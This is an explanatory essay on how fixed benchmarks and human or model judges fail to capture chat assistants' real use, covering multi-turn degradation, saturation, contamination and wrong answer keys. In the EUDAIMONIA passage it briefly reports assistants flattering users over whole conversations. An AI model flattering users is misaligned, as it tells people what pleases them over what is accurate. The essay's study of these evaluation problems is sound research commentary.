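# Why fixed benchmarks miss much of what chat assistants do, and where human evaluation reaches its limits

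## What chat assistants do and how language models have been tested

A chat assistant is a language model trained to hold a conversation and carry out whatever a user asks in ordinary words. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made such assistants familiar. People use them for tasks as different as drafting letters, making sense of a diagnosis and repairing a program. Researchers mostly compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where surveyors cut a groove into a surface as a reference point for measuring heights. Many of the best-known language benchmarks were designed when a language program did one narrow job, so they are poorly suited to testing a general assistant.

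### From language model to chat assistant

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next in a given text. Developers train it on a vast body of text, much of it web pages, by adjusting its internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. To write, the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats. A model with only this training is called a base model.

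A base model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. All of it resembles text from a web page. The problem, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), is that predicting web text is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

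Instruction tuning is the first step towards closing that gap. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 existing datasets, wrote ten templates for each to phrase the task as a plain-English request, and trained a model with 137 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) on the mixture. They tested it on kinds of task left out of the training, and it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples first. When they removed the instructions from the training data and kept only the inputs and outputs, results on new kinds of task fell substantially. Instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks.

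The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues used at OpenAI, about 40 contractors first wrote sample answers for a round of tuning. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. If answer A scores d higher than answer B, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 1 means about 73%. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the assistant to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which was more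 than a hundred times larger.

Developers have since added more training stages, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. According to Lambert, RLHF contributes mainly to style and to meeting preferences that are hard to quantify, and less to ability.

Nobody in this process lists what the assistant is for. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their requests from what customers typed into an early version of the system, and had contractors sort them. Writing new text accounted for 45.6% of requests, open questions for 12.4%, brainstorming for 11.2%, classification for 3.5%, and questions with a closed answer for 2.6%. These figures predate ChatGPT and describe people trying out a developer tool, so the exact shares are surely different now. Still, the requests differed greatly from the public datasets of the time, which favoured classification and question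 answering because a program could score them. The researchers found that those uses made up about 18% of requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

### Closed-ended and open-ended tasks

A *closed-ended task* has one or a few correct answers, so responses can be checked against an answer key. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces one such chemistry question, about bromine at standard temperature and pressure, with four options: a colourless gas, a red-brown volatile liquid, a colourless volatile liquid and a yellow metallic solid. The correct answer is B, the red-brown liquid, and a model that returns any other letter gets no credit.

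An *open-ended task* has many acceptable answers of differing quality. Suppose a tenant wants help with a letter to a landlord who has ignored a leak for two months, and the letter must not antagonise the landlord. A hundred good letters might not share a sentence. Some would be firmer and some warmer, and which is better depends partly on the landlord. A letter could also read well but get the tenant's legal rights wrong. In *Lecture 12* of a Stanford course on language processing, Hashimoto describes the move to open-ended tasks as a change from a few correct answers to thousands, which are better or worse rather than simply right or wrong.

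Evaluators score answers in three main ways. With an *answer key*, a program compares the model's answer with a stored one, which is fast, cheap and repeatable. Researchers have tried to extend this method to open-ended text by counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer. Hashimoto shows how this can fail, using a question about whether a student is enjoying the lectures. When the reference answer is "Heck yes!", the reply "Heck no!" scores 0.67 and "Yup." scores zero.

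A *human judge* reads the answer and grades it, or picks the better of two answers to the same request, which is a *pairwise comparison*. The judge may be a passing user or a contractor, or a professional in the relevant field, as in OpenAI's GDPval. A *model judge* is a language model that does the same reading and grading in a person's place. (Critique models, which list possible faults for someone else to weigh, are a relative of the model judge.)

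Most benchmarks still score answers at least partly by exact matching against an answer key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. Exact matching contributed to the score in 81.3% of them, judgments by a language model in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%.

### From film reviews to exams

Early datasets tested one skill each. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) tested whether a program could work out the sentiment of a sentence from its parts. They broke 11,855 sentences from film reviews into 215,154 phrases and had three people rate each phrase. Programs that ignore word order handle negation badly. The new network reached 85.4% accuracy at sorting single sentences into positive and negative, a task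 on which no system had passed 80% for several years.

Reading comprehension tests came next. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a program could find the answer to a question in a passage. The dataset has 107,785 questions on Wikipedia articles. For example, the answer to a question about what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity", a word in the passage. Every answer is a stretch of the passage, which the researchers considered an advantage because such answers are easier to evaluate than free-form ones.

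A program built to sort film reviews could not answer a SQuAD question. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed *GLUE* to reward systems whose knowledge of English carried over from one task to another. They collected nine tasks on sentences and pairs of sentences, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, and averaged the results into a single score. Several tasks had little training data, which favoured systems that could use knowledge gained elsewhere.

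Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, estimated human performance on GLUE at 87.1. By July 2019 the best system had scored 88.4. The human score came from non-expert crowd workers who had learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples, so the result was less dramatic than it sounds. Still, GLUE had little room left to measure improvement. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) replaced it with eight harder tasks. In one of them, the system must decide whether "board" means the same thing in "room and board" as in a sentence about nailing boards across windows. The designers wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve, so they ruled out tasks that required specialist knowledge. They also required automatic scores that matched human judgement well, which excluded some text-generation tasks.

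*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how the field came to treat this family of tests as a general marker of progress in language. The tests were a narrow basis for that judgment, because they consisted of short puzzles that left out specialist knowledge and most writing.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) brought specialist knowledge back into language model testing. Models had by then been trained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, but nobody had measured how much of that knowledge they could use. The benchmark, MMLU, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, many of them from practice exams. Random guessing would score 25%. Crowd workers scored 34.5%, the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, and the researchers estimated, partly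 by educated guess, that experts would score 89.8%. The researchers knew of proposals to test models on the text that models write, but chose multiple choice because such text is hard to evaluate and has no standard metric.

Ease of scoring shaped what SQuAD, SuperGLUE and MMLU tested. This was a reasonable compromise for testing reading and recall, but it became a poor one once models were used as assistants that write.

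### Testing conversation after 2022

Users strongly preferred the new chat models to the base models they were built from, yet benchmarks such as MMLU barely distinguished the two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with LLaMA-13B, a base model, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations. The researchers asked both an MMLU question about what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, and both correctly answered that the money supply increases. The researchers then asked for three examples of how this affects the user's daily life. LLaMA repeated its point about the money supply, while Vicuna wrote a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment.

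To capture that difference, Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and opened Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models. They built both to find out which answers people prefer. Asking for an overall preference is practical because the evaluator doesn't have to define what a good answer is, though Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2023), in *Post Turing*, regard this as something of an evasion.

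In its paragraph on interest rates, Vicuna wrote that mortgage and car loan rates go up when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. This is wrong, because buying bonds pushes their price up and interest rates down, which is a large part of why central banks do it. GPT-4, acting as the judge, rated the answer relevant and accurate. Many human readers would have accepted it too, since the paragraph is clear, well organised and on the subject.

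That exchange raises the questions of what a fixed test leaves out about an assistant and which faults in the assistant's answers human judges miss.

### Measuring the tests and the judges

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Imagine a test of letter-writing made up of 100 multiple-choice grammar questions. Model A gets 95 right and model B gets 80. Housing advisers then compare the two models' letters to landlords and prefer B's in 70 cases out of 100. The grammar scores may be accurate, but they have low construct validity as a measure of letter-writing, and a buyer who relied on them would choose the wrong model. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles in their review offered evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark.

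The usual first check on human judges is *inter-rater agreement*, or how often two judges give the same verdict on the same material. If two people compare the same 100 pairs of answers and pick the same winner in 73 of them, their agreement is 73%. The contractors who trained InstructGPT, the model that Ouyang and colleagues produced with RLHF, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two verdicts would agree half the time, so 73% is only 23 percentage points above chance.

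Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they are right. Two readers who both approve the paragraph on interest rates agree completely, whether or not it is correct. To find out what reviewers miss, researchers need two other numbers. The *catch rate* is the share of real errors that a reviewer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly flags. If a report has 100 statements, 20 of them false, a reviewer who flags 12 of the false statements and 4 of the 80 true ones has a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Neither number means much alone, because a reviewer who flagged every statement would catch all the errors and be useless. Calculating either rate also requires knowing which statements are false. Nobody has that list for an ordinary answer from an assistant, so researchers often plant errors in a text before giving it to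 reviewers.

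## How a fixed benchmark produces a score, and what each step leaves out

Researchers build and score a fixed benchmark in five steps. They choose an ability to test, collect questions that require it, set the format for the questions and answers, score each answer against a key, and average the scores. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, is a simple example. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long it will take him to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The model gets the whole problem in one message, a program checks whether the final number is 5, and the benchmark score is the share of problems the model gets right.

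These choices suit an arithmetic test. Applied to a chat assistant, each of them drops part of the work that users ask for.

### Naming an ability

Social scientists call a quantity that can't be measured directly, such as a model's reasoning, a *construct*. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks on whether a group of tests captures a construct. Models' scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, which is *convergent validity*. Those scores should also track each other more closely than they track scores on tests of other abilities, which is *discriminant validity*. If the models that do well on one mathematics benchmark do badly on another, at least one benchmark is measuring something besides mathematical reasoning.

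Bean and colleagues studied how benchmark makers handle this step. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then cut them to 522. Twenty-nine experts kept 445 of these and answered a fixed list of questions about the ability each benchmark is meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its claims. A second reviewer repeated the work for 46 articles, and agreement between the two reviewers was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is only moderate agreement, so the review's percentages are better read as rough estimates. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

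Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to test, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, meaning that other researchers define the same word differently or that it has no clear definition. "Harmlessness" is one example. In 61.2% of cases the ability combined several smaller ones, which a single score can't separate.

Being a good assistant is a composite of this kind, and some of its parts have no agreed name. To write the tenant's letter to a landlord, an assistant has to know housing law, use correct grammar, and judge how firm to be with this particular landlord. Benchmark makers can name the first two skills and write questions about them. The third may determine whether the landlord fixes the leak, but it is harder to name and even harder to test.

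A benchmark can also mislead when people later claim it measures a broader ability than it was built to test. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but they were less comfortable treating it as a test of general logical reasoning, since its problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

### Collecting the questions

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its makers could have asked. According to Bean and colleagues, 43.3% of benchmarks included questions their makers wrote by hand, 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% took material from human exams and other existing sources. Many combined several of these. Readily available datasets made up all of 12.3% of benchmarks and part of another 27.0%. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

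Borrowed questions reflect their writers' habits. AIME, an American mathematics competition that developers often use to test models, bars calculators, so its writers pick numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers.

The larger omission is that the samples leave out much of what people ask for. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used language models to sort one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. No researcher read the messages. By the end of the period, writing and seeking information each made up about 24% of messages, and about 29% were for practical guidance, meaning advice fitted to the user, such as a running plan for someone's current level of fitness. Over the whole period, computer programming accounted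 for 4.2% of messages and mathematical calculation for 3%.

*Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) lists 19 benchmarks commonly reported in the release notes of seven developers. Ten of them test mathematics or programming.

Miller and Tang also sorted everyday use into six capabilities. They started from a survey of Danish workers and checked the capabilities against the 100 most common work tasks in four million prompts to Anthropic's Claude. The developers' benchmarks covered three of the six: finding information, technical assistance and summarising. In a wider search, Miller and Tang found two tests of writing but no widely adopted benchmark for the other two capabilities, reviewing a user's work and putting data in order.

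That conclusion is a little too strong, because their "reviewing work" category includes correcting errors in software, which SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming faults, does test. But it seems right for prose, where the gap matters most. Chatterji and colleagues found that about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT are to edit, critique, translate or otherwise rework text the user supplies. Part of an editor's skill is leaving good sentences alone, which a test made of exam questions doesn't measure.

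Message counts don't measure importance, since a user may value one repair to a failing program more than fifty recipes. The ChatGPT sample also covers only consumer accounts, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that much programming has moved to other tools, citing a study of Claude in which programming made up 33% of work-related conversations. The figures show that a model could improve on most of the advertised benchmarks without getting better at most of what consumers request, but they don't show that code benchmarks are a waste of effort.

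Newer data show a similar pattern. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), practical guidance, writing and seeking information are still the leading uses, while multimedia, which includes making and analysing images, has reached 7.8% of messages. People are more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to ask ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task rather than answer a question. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users double the number of distinct kinds of task they have tried within six months of signing up, and that more than half of active users write mainly in a language other than English. But OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, excludes business accounts and the company's programming tool, and OpenAI warns that technical uses are probably underrepresented.

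A similar tilt appears in tests of agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating a web browser, a desktop or other software. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to a US government catalogue of occupations. The great majority of the tasks fell in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of American jobs. Only 1.4% were in management and 0.3% in legal work, even though about 70% of legal work takes place on a computer. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", meaning that benchmark makers favour fields where instructions are easy to state and results are easy to verify. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. It groups 8,372 task descriptions from the same catalogue into 18 kinds of work activity, so that benchmark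 makers can report which kinds a test covers.

### Fixing the form of the exchange

A GSM8K problem is complete in a single message, and the model answers once. People rarely include everything in their first message to a chat assistant. They notice what they forgot to mention and add it in a later message.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how assistants perform when users give the details of a question over several messages. They split about 600 existing benchmark questions into pieces. The questions came from six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to other software, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. One arithmetic problem, about a boy named Jay making snowballs, became five messages. In the first, the user asks only how long it will be before Jay is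 ready for the snowball fight. In later ones, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that some melt. A second language model played the user. It chose the piece that best fitted the conversation and reworded it, revealing at most one piece per message. The conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out.

Each assistant also received the original question in a single message and, as a control, all the pieces together in a bulleted list. If splitting the question had damaged it, scores on the list would have dropped too. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores on the list averaged 95.1% of scores on the original. When the same pieces arrived one at a time, scores averaged 39% lower than on the original. GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on arithmetic and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries.

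To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers ran every question ten times for each model in each setting and compared the good runs with the bad ones. They defined two quantities for each question:

- *Aptitude* is the score at the 90th percentile of the runs, or roughly how well the model does on a good day.
- *Unreliability* is the score at the 90th percentile minus the score at the 10th.

Aptitude fell by about 15% when the question came in pieces, while unreliability more than doubled, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same question. Laban and colleagues trace this to premature answers. The assistant guesses at whatever the user hasn't mentioned yet, writes a full solution, and then keeps parts of it even when later messages contradict them. Restating all the information in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6.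 That was still well below the 93.0 it scored when given the original question at the start, apparently because the earlier wrong attempts were still affecting its answers.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that this loss occurs because the model misreads what the user wants, not because it lacks ability. They report a method that recovers much of the loss, and the small fall in aptitude fits their explanation. The distinction matters less to someone choosing an assistant, because working out what the user wants is part of the assistant's job.

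A more practical objection is that the users were simulated. Few people reveal one fact per message, and a real user may notice a wrong guess and correct it. Other features of the design favor the assistant. Every conversation supplies all the necessary information by the end, which many real ones don't. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) also explain that the assistant gets credit for its best attempt in the conversation, whereas it has only one attempt in the single-message setting. They expect larger losses in real use, but establishing that would require real conversations.

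The models in the experiment are also old. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) acknowledged this concern in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, when the paper won an award at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, but they judged its conclusions still relevant to the best current models. Later experiments mostly support those conclusions. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) used simulated users who changed their minds as well as adding details. A user might ask for a restaurant in New York, mention being vegan, switch to Brooklyn, and then want to book a table. After six such changes, the conversation arrives at the original benchmark question, so the original answer key still applies.

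GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on GSM8K under this treatment, and all nine models lost between 16% and 23% of their single-message score. Results on real programming faults varied much more. GPT 5.5 fell from 86% to 80%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 86% to 84%, a difference of one problem in a set of 50. Three other models dropped to zero. Tack and colleagues report that several models, including GPT 5.1, reached their limit of 100 actions per message and ran out of time, so the zeros partly reflect that limit. Two models were allowed 200 actions, and the score of one of them, DeepSeek V3.2, did not drop.

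*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) provides a less artificial test by using follow-up questions from real patients. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 out of 100 on patients' opening questions and 59.0 on later ones, as scored by a model judge. However, the later questions are different and may be harder. Laban and colleagues avoided that problem by keeping the question the same.

Training can reduce the performance lost when information arrives over several messages. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) had small models learn from their own single-message answers. When the information came in pieces, the models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering. Accuracy generally fell over the course of a conversation, but at least one model stayed nearly as accurate as it began.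 Two assistants with the same score on single questions may therefore behave quite differently by the fifth message, and a buyer can't tell from the score which one will do better.

Assistants' rankings change less than their scores when a benchmark tests whole conversations instead of replies to an opening message. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests assistants both ways for undesirable conduct such as flattery. The two rankings of 15 models had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. But Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell from fifth and sixth place on opening messages to 11th and 14th on whole conversations, largely because they flattered users and imitated human speech far more often in whole conversations.

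### Scoring against a key

Once the question and the form are settled, a program checks whether the answer is right. For the snowball problem, it checks only for a 5, not the explanation, so an answer that reaches 5 through two errors that cancel out earns full credit. This is harmless if the user needs only the number. But Chatterji and colleagues found that about 10% of ChatGPT messages are requests for tutoring or teaching. A pupil who asks about Jay's snowballs needs to understand why 2 every 15 minutes means 8 an hour, and the score doesn't depend on whether the answer explains this.

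Exact matching can also penalise a correct answer in the wrong format. Bean and colleagues point out that 21.1% of benchmarks require a particular output format, such as data laid out for another program to read, and that some models have difficulty producing it. A low score may then reflect formatting errors rather than wrong answers.

Counting the words shared with a reference answer failed on Hashimoto's two-word "Heck yes!", but one might hope that it works better on full sentences. Suppose the reference is "They walked to the grocery store", and two models offer the following:

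| Answer | Shared words | Shared two-word runs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| They walked to the hardware store | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0.54 |
| They went food shopping on foot | 1 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 0 |

The top answer gets the key fact wrong, while the bottom one is a fair paraphrase. BLEU, a metric originally developed for machine translation, counts matching runs of consecutive words as well as single words. It takes the share of the answer's runs of one, two, three and four words that occur in the reference, multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root. For the hardware store, that gives (5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4), or about 0.54. (BLEU also penalises answers shorter than the reference, which makes no difference here.) The paraphrase has no two-word run in common with the reference, so the product is zero. Counting longer runs therefore lowers the score for rewording more than counting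 single words does.

Having several reference answers helps, since one may happen to use the model's wording. This works reasonably well for a translated sentence, which has a limited range of good versions, but not for the letter to the landlord. Zheng and colleagues considered BLEU and similar metrics ineffective for the open-ended questions in MT-Bench, most of which have no reference answer.

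The method is still used. Laban and colleagues kept BLEU for their table captions because the original benchmark used it, and the best of their 15 models scored 54.8 out of 100 when it received the request in one message. That score could mean that almost half the captions were poor, or that most were fine but worded differently from the reference captions.

### Averaging

The last step turns hundreds of results into one number. Laban and colleagues' results for single, complete messages include a pair of models for which this goes visibly wrong:

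| Task | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 88.4 | 99.4 |
| Database queries | 93.6 | 92.1 |
| Software commands | 96.1 | 97.0 |
| Table captions | 42.1 | 27.0 |
| Arithmetic | 93.8 | 95.5 |
| Document summaries | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| **Mean** | **73.0** | **72.9** |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o have about the same mean score across the six tasks, but different users would prefer different models. A programmer would want DeepSeek-R1, which failed on fewer than 1 in 100 of the Python problems, while GPT-4o failed on more than 1 in 10. Someone who mostly captions tables would probably want GPT-4o. The mean gives each task equal weight, but few people divide their time equally among the six.

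The mean also combines scores as if they were on the same scale. The Python score is the percentage of functions that ran correctly, the caption score is a BLEU score, and the summary score comes from a model judge. Ten points on one of these scales have no fixed equivalent on another. With a different caption metric, the two models might not have tied.

Averaging over questions also hides how serious mistakes are. A wrong release date for a film and a wrong dose of a medicine each count as one wrong answer. Averaging over repeated runs hides unreliability. A model that scores 70 every time has the same mean as one that scores 100 in seven runs out of ten and zero in the other three. Many users would accept a somewhat lower mean to avoid the zeros.

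Chance also affects the score. If a model would answer 90% of all possible questions correctly, its score on a random sample of 100 has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. Another equally good set of 100 questions could easily raise the score from 90 to 93 and put the model ahead of a rival. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Readers of the others have to work out for themselves whether a two-point lead could be due to chance.

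### The argument against closed-ended tests, and the reply

Zheng and colleagues argued in 2023 that closed-ended tests are inadequate for chat assistants. They noted that benchmarks fail to separate chat models from the base models that users like far less, so users must value something the benchmarks don't measure. They attributed this to the benchmarks' narrow range of tasks, which test core knowledge but not how well a model follows instructions over several messages or answers open-ended questions.

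Zheng and colleagues reviewed three kinds of existing benchmarks. Core-knowledge tests such as MMLU and GSM8K require a short, specific answer that a program can check. Instruction-following benchmarks are slightly more open-ended and more varied. Conversational benchmarks come closest to real use, but Zheng and colleagues considered their questions too simple and too uniform to challenge the newest assistants.

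Zheng and colleagues are right that if two models score alike and people consistently prefer one of them, the score has missed a difference. But the preference alone doesn't show what that difference is. They treat preference as a direct measure of an assistant's usefulness in open-ended conversation, and Vicuna's fluent but mistaken paragraph on interest rates is a reason to be careful with that step. They also compare base models with chat models, so their evidence doesn't settle whether benchmark scores can predict people's preferences among finished assistants, which all have conversational training.

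Benchmark makers can fairly reply that they never claimed to measure more. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and Bean and colleagues agree that it does so reasonably well. MMLU was designed to measure knowledge. Closed-ended tests are also cheap enough to run on every new version of a model, and anyone can repeat them and get nearly the same result. Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and therefore propose using both kinds of test together. Scoring against an answer key also avoids rewarding a confident tone, which can sway human raters.

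This defends the tests better than it defends how people use them. Miller and Tang note that developers' technical reports and public leaderboards rely heavily on aggregate benchmark scores to rank assistants overall. Benchmark makers could discourage this by explaining how their test relates to ordinary use, but only 31.2% of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

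The best support for the makers' position may come from the experiments on conversation. Both Laban and colleagues and Tack and colleagues built their simulations from existing closed-ended questions, so that a program could use the answer keys to grade the outcome of a long exchange. Preparing the questions for each of the six tasks took Laban and colleagues one to four hours of manual work, and they estimated the cost of all 200,000 conversations at around $5,000. A closed-ended test can evidently be adapted to a more natural form of exchange at modest expense, but not to requests that have no answer key, which include most of the writing and practical guidance that people ask for.

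## Why fixed questions stop telling models apart

A closed-ended test also becomes less informative with age, even about the narrow ability it was written to measure. Models approach the top score, and some were trained on the questions. Mistakes in the answer key hardly matter while models fail most questions, but they start to determine the ranking as scores near the maximum.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress. It went from nearly impossible to saturated in 14 months. The best model solved about 5% of the problems when the set launched in July 2025, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% (Epoch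 AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current version of the benchmark has 43 problems, and Epoch scores models on the 41 it keeps private. A model that scores 97.6% has therefore solved 40 of the 41, and a better model could solve only one more. Suppose one model would fail on 4% of all problems of this kind and another on 2%. The second makes half as many mistakes, but on 41 problems we would expect it to solve only 0.8 more than the first. On 1,000 problems we would expect it to solve 20 more, which is a larger difference than chance would usually produce.

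Small differences in how evaluators run a test can also change a model's score by more than the gap between the top models. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch study in which one model's score varied between 74% and 80% depending on the settings.

The usual response is a harder test, but a test can also be too hard to separate models. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none, so the test could not separate those four.

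### Contamination and faulty tests

Contamination means a benchmark's questions or answers are in a model's training data. If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and would get a share p of the others right, its score is c + (1 − c)p. A model with a true ability of 70% that has memorised a fifth of the answers scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76%. It ranks above a model with a true ability of 75% that has memorised none.

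SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented recent case. It consists of 500 real bugs in open-source Python programs. The model gets a description of each bug and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its change. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed a larger collection and removed flawed problems. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and recommended that other developers do the same.

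OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one reason. The researchers had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identifier.

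The other reason is that correct repairs often failed the hidden tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. In others, the tests check for features that the description doesn't specify.

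That 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. If all of them are impossible without inside knowledge, an excellent programmer could score at most 83.6%, while the best model at the time scored 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points. Unfair tests increase the advantage of having seen the answer. In one case, GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had recalled a setting from the program's release notes that the tests required but the problem description left out.

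The audit doesn't show how many points contamination added. GPT-5 could see the official repairs and kept probing until a model revealed something, which works well for detecting exposure but doesn't measure its effect. OpenAI also chose problems that were difficult for o3, so the fault rate in the other 362 is probably much lower. Still, the audit's conclusion seems right for the leading models, because the gaps between their scores were smaller than the number of points in doubt. The gains made in 2024, when scores were far lower, are less suspect.

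Rebuilding a test with new material can give a rough idea of how much familiarity with the old material raised scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark, and 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of the drop may have come from the new problems being harder.

### Wrong answer keys

If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that is always right scores about 95%. A model can score higher only by matching some of the key's wrong answers. It might match them because the key was in its training data, or because it makes the same common mistake as the person who wrote the question. Suppose a model correctly answers 98% of the questions where the key is right, and matches the key on 60% of the questions where it is wrong. It scores 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 60, or 96.1%, which is higher than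 the score of the model that is always right.

Some error rates are far above 5%. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 expert-level questions meant to challenge the strongest models. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, checked the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% of them, give or take 3.7 points, according to the LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) adds that FutureHouse checked 321 questions, using one of its own AI agents and independent experts. The literature supported about half of the answers, and the remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

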